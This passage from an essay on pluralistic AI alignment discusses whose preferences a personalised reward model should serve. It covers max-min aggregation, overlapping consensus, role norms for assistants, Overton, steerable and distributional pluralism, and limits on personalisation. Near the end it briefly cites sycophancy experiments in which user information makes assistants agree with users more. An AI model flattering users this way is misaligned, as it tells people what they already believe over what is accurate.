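where α measures aversion to inequality. Setting α to 0 gives the ordinary average, and as α grows the result approaches the lowest utility. (At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

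In the school example, 80% of parents value the detailed letter at 10 and the rest value it at 1, while all parents value the plain letter at 6, so it scores 6 at every α. The detailed letter scores 8.2 at α = 0, 6.3 at α = 1 and 3.6 at α = 2. The plain letter scores higher once α exceeds about 1.1, so someone can favour it without believing that only the worst-off matter.

Hostile preferences are a serious problem for this position. Suppose a few users score every courteous answer 0 and an answer that insults an ethnic minority 8, while everyone else scores the courteous answers 7 and the insult 1. The lowest score is 0 for the courteous answers and 1 for the insult, so a max-min policy would produce the insult. Maximizing the average score is less vulnerable to a small hostile group, unless the group's preferences are intense enough to outweigh everyone else's.

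A Rawlsian can reply that these users are hard to please rather than badly off, since Rawls was concerned with people who lack things like rights, income and opportunity. A developer could act on this by counting only what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call welfare preferences, which concern a person's own life and exclude wishes about other people's welfare. I see no way to identify these preferences from predicted choices alone, because a choice doesn't show why someone made it. The developer would need other evidence of disadvantage, such as income or disability, and would have to decide which preferences to disregard.

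For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the annotators whom the harm would affect most directly. These annotators may deserve it, and they also tend to know more about the effects.

In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel applies Rawls's theory of justice to AI systems that shape the basic structure of society. He argues that such systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. These requirements would clearly apply to using AI to help decide who receives welfare payments, but not to using it to write a poem.

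### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else of it by evidence and argument. Building that theory into a powerful technology would then impose one group's values on the rest. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people could accept for AI in particular while still disagreeing about morality in general.

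Rawls called it an overlapping consensus when people endorse the same rule without accepting one another's reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, some because they see a contract between citizens and the state, and others because rights have a good record of limiting harm. Gabriel considers two other routes to fair principles, the veil of ignorance and democratic decision. With a vote, people have actually endorsed the rule, which a good argument alone doesn't ensure.

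Such agreement may be shallower than it looks. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these words mean and whom they apply to. Companies and private industry had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation. Human rights present a similar difficulty. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but offer little guidance on how to help someone, while rights to goods such as health care offer more guidance but have less support.

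A reward model has to rank any two answers, and a shared principle against cruelty doesn't determine which of two kind answers is better. This seems to me a smaller problem than it first appears, because shared principles can exclude some answers and leave the ranking of the rest to the user. Gabriel reaches a similar view, recommending principles that place human direction within a widely endorsed moral framework.

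### The norms of an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the thing to satisfy or combine, as the other positions largely do. They point out that annotators mostly don't report their own preferences, because developers ask them which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A baking judge who loves chocolate can still give the lemon cake the higher mark, and the InstructGPT contractors were in much the same position when they judged answers for somebody else. On this account, annotators' choices are evidence about a standard, and a system should meet that standard.

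The standard for a general assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one part of life carries over to another. It recognises that some choices are hard and helps the person make them without pretending to know the best option. It attends to the values behind a request, which may outweigh the request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help someone hurt them.

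A persona still matters here, but as information about how to help. Suppose a user who likes very short answers asks how to mix two cleaning products that produce a toxic gas when combined. A reward fitted to this user's choices might favour a one-line recipe. A good assistant would use the one line to warn the user about the gas. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, and that learning how to help someone in light of those preferences is a separate task.

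A definition of "a good assistant" may hide the values of whoever wrote it, since people disagree about how frank or deferential an assistant should be and whether it should volunteer moral advice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the people affected should negotiate the norms, with different norms for different kinds of system. If those people can't agree, developers could use the norms people would probably agree to, or let each group run its own system where this does little harm to others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people will find it easier to agree on standards than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

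That last claim is plausible, though developers would still need a rule for combining judgements. What counts as good assistance is a better question to ask annotators, but some of them will disagree about it, and a reward model trained on thousands of their opinions will pool those disagreements as before.

A 2026 reply, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, takes up the argument against preferences as a target and adds that preference training uses a static snapshot. Developers fix the training signal when they collect the data, and the deployed model keeps optimising it while users and the world change. A role norm learned once from annotators' judgements would have the same problem.

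### Three kinds of pluralism

The five positions concern who should have authority over the reward. Developers who decide to respect several views must also decide what an assistant should do with them. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. To compare them, suppose that 60% of a population thinks assisted dying is acceptable for terminally ill adults and 40% thinks it is wrong.

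| Kind of pluralism | What the assistant does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents both views in one answer | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from the perspective specified for it | Someone must decide which perspectives it may adopt |
| Distributional | Supports each view as often as the population does, here 60% and 40% of the time | Common opinions may be harmful, and someone must choose the population |

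Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. A persona input most directly serves steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalised reward models as steerable, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) associates steerable pluralism with user sovereignty.

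A persona-conditioned reward model could also support the other two kinds of pluralism, distributional and Overton. A developer could get roughly distributional behaviour by drawing a persona at random from the population for each conversation and giving the answer that persona would favour. For an Overton answer, the developer could predict many people's ratings and use a voting rule that selects several winners. Conitzer and colleagues suggest combining such winners into a single reply, for example as a list. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more direct approach, training one small model to present several perspectives, where an earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to summarise them.

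Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether standard alignment training reduces distributional pluralism. They compared language models' answers with people's on opinion surveys and a personality questionnaire, before and after the training. Almost every model moved further from the human distribution. For a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the distance from American survey answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical distributions. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, and the researchers weren't sure they were comparing matching versions of it.

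Whether a model should reproduce a population's spread of opinion depends on its purpose. The spread matters a good deal to a social scientist using a model to simulate survey respondents. But an assistant that reproduced it would tell some people that a safe vaccine is dangerous, because some members of the population believe that.

### Three requests: a poem, assisted dying and a vaccine

Two users with opposite personas can make the same request. A user who loves strict rhyme and one who prefers free verse might both ask for a wedding poem. A religious opponent of assisted dying and a supporter who cares most about personal choice might both ask whether it is wrong. Someone who trusts doctors and someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous might both ask whether the measles vaccine is safe.

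| Position | Poem | Assisted dying | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual user | The user's taste decides | Each user may hear their own view | Each may hear their own belief, unless informed preferences replace it |
| Open voting rule | One style for all, unless voters leave it to users | The winning view, or several winners together | As accurate as the voters are |
| Worst-off group | Little at stake | Depends on who counts as worst off | Protect those most at risk from the disease |
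| Fair shared principles | Leave it to the user | Don't impose one moral doctrine | Don't mislead people about risks |
| Role norms | Serve the user's taste | Inform the user and leave the choice open | Tell the truth in a way the user can take in |

When a user asks for a wedding poem, the score should change with the persona. How good the poem is for that user depends mostly on whether they like it, and nobody else has much of a claim on how it rhymes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards in narrow settings like this, where people are willing to trade one quality against another. The case is different if the user asks for verses that humiliate the groom's former wife, because she has an interest in the content, however well it rhymes.

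These positions lead to different results on assisted dying. A max-min rule gives no clear answer until someone decides who is worst off, which might be dying patients who cannot get help to end their lives or disabled people who fear that legalization would put pressure on them. A simple majority vote would give users on both sides the same view, even though thoughtful people might be split roughly equally.

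How much the persona should shape the answer depends on the request. If the religious user wants a speech against assisted dying, the assistant can write a one-sided speech, and it should do the same for the supporter. If the user asks what their own tradition teaches, the content should depend on the tradition. But the question was whether assisted dying is wrong, and the assistant shouldn't tell people their opinion is correct just because they hold it. The persona can reasonably affect which arguments come first, which terms the answer uses and how much it explains, but it shouldn't determine whether the answer includes the other side.

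Neither user's belief affects whether the vaccine is safe, but medical facts about the user do. The measles vaccine is safe for most people, but doctors don't give it during pregnancy or to people with severely weakened immune systems, because it contains a live virus. A score can reasonably change when the persona mentions pregnancy, since that changes the medical question, but changing the verdict because the persona mentions distrust of doctors is a mistake. Distrust may still affect the explanation, which could begin with the side effect the user has heard about and describe how researchers checked it.

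*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines an answer as correct if evidence can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It defines an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. A false belief about vaccines could therefore count as reasonable merely because it is popular. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions and warn about false balance, but it would be safer to settle what the evidence shows before considering how many people agree.

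How much authority a preference has depends on whether the question is one of taste, value or fact. On a matter of taste, if a user likes an answer, that largely makes it right for them. On a matter of value, people have authority over many decisions in their own lives, but holding a view doesn't make it true, and others may have to live under a law based on it. On a matter of fact, a preference has no authority, though a persona may describe circumstances that change the question.

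Adding an accuracy score to a personal-fit score wouldn't account for these differences. If an accurate answer leads by two points on accuracy and a false one leads by three points on fit, the false one gets the higher total. It would be better to check accuracy first, without the persona, and let the conditioned reward rank only the answers that pass. With best-of-16 selection, for example, the distrustful user would get the most suitable of the accurate answers. This depends on the accuracy check, which will also make mistakes.

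Many requests also mix the three. "Should I vaccinate my daughter?" involves medical evidence, her health and a parent's responsibilities. "Should schools require vaccination?" is mostly a question of value, but a false claim about safety could determine the answer. A developer therefore has to apply the distinctions to the separate claims and choices within an answer, rather than sort whole prompts into three categories with one rule for each.

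### Bounds on personalisation and the objections to it

Several of these arguments lead to the same compromise, letting users shape an assistant's answers within limits. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) develops this into a policy proposal. It describes the benefits and risks of personalised language models, then proposes a framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. It assumes that such models would soon be feasible and that people would want them, but leaves open how to build them and enforce the rules.

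One natural way to decide whose preferences a reward serves would be to rank the law, the company and the user in three tiers. The law might forbid help with violence for any persona. A company that runs a homework service could also rule out writing complete essays, and a pupil could then ask for simple language or more examples. Each tier narrows the choices left to the next, so the user's persona affects the reward only within the limits set by the law and the company.

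Sorensen and colleagues favour models that can be steered to many perspectives within an acceptable range, and suggest that developers may want to disallow some, such as hate speech. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an assistant should promote its user's interests and values only as far as it can without harming or endangering other people.

Limits on harmful content don't address stereotyping. If a persona consists of demographic facts, the model must guess a person's views from their group. Suppose 70% of older churchgoers in some country oppose assisted dying. A system that assumes they all oppose it will be wrong about three in ten, and those three may have had to think harder than most about the issue. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes can oversimplify complex people, and that attributes may need to be considered in combination. Being both young and devout can suggest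 something about a person's views that neither attribute suggests alone.

Using past choices instead of demographics reduces guesswork about a person's preferences but may not eliminate it. A model can infer a person's religion or class from their choices and then treat them much like others who seem to share it. Developers could sensibly limit this by letting users state their views or correct what the model has inferred about them, and by using demographic facts only when they are relevant to the request, such as age in a question about pensions.

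Another objection is that a persona can violate privacy by revealing things a user never chose to disclose. A user vector fitted to someone's questions about prayer times or symptoms may implicitly encode their religion or health. On an account shared by a family, a reply that assumes a teenager's sexuality could also reveal it to their parents.

Small groups need to supply relatively more data before a reward model can learn their preferences, and protecting the worst-off requires some way to identify them. The people who would benefit most from a conditioned reward may therefore have to give up the most privacy, even though they are often the people disclosure could harm most. Keeping the persona on the user's device, or limiting it to settings the user chooses, would reduce the risk but give the model less to learn from.

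The last objection is that users will hear only what they already think. Experiments on sycophancy show that information about a user can make some assistants agree with that user more, but not that people's opinions narrow over months of use. The concern is still reasonable, because someone could prefer each agreeable answer at the time and later regret never having met a good argument against their view. Losing the habit of answering one another may also harm other citizens, and a reward fitted to individual satisfaction has no term for that harm.

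Limiting personalization by subject would help. An assistant could match a user's taste in style but include other reasonable views when the user asks for a verdict on a contested moral question. Some users will find that paternalistic, and their objection is reasonable if they have clearly asked for only one side. The case for including other views is stronger when the system has inferred the user's opinion, because the user may not know that those views have been left out.

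### Who sets the bounds

Companies currently set most of these limits for their own assistants, sometimes after a consultation. Deciding which moral views count as reasonable is itself a moral decision, and it applies to every user whatever their persona, so to that extent the limits bring back a single set of values. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of permitted perspectives may be subjective or arbitrary.

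A boundary on acceptable answers can settle far fewer comparisons than a full ranking. Ranking 16 candidate answers settles 120 pairwise comparisons. If a boundary excludes two of the answers, the user's preferences can still settle the 91 comparisons among the other 14. People who disagree about the best answer may agree that two are unacceptable. How much this helps depends on how many answers the boundary leaves. If it permits only one position on assisted dying, the persona can change little besides the tone of an answer.

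Different countries could set different bounds, which would suit local values better than one global rule. Gabriel cautions that a widely supported local practice can still be oppressive, and that governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to use AI however they like. He adds that disagreements between societies can lead to conflict, and that a global technology may be hard to divide along national lines.

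Building separate systems for separate groups has a similar appeal. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up, so nobody has to eat somewhere they dislike. But a government may need one system whose decisions affect every citizen, and systems with different goals may come into conflict. Separate systems also don't help people who disagree with the rest of their own group.

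Bounds also need revision. Freedman imagines that the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 to study artificial intelligence had built it and aligned it with the values of their time. If people had used it as widely as they now use language models, it would still be imposing those values on a society that had come to see them as repressive. Gabriel likewise warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since we may be making serious moral errors. Yet bounds that are easy to revise are also easier for a company or a government to change for its own purposes.

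That is partly why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI, and for wider participation in designing it, alongside technical work. Not every decision needs such a process, since a user who dislikes an assistant's style can change it without consulting anyone. But users who think a company has wrongly excluded their view from the reasonable range can't change that themselves. They need to know who made the decision, why, and how to challenge it.
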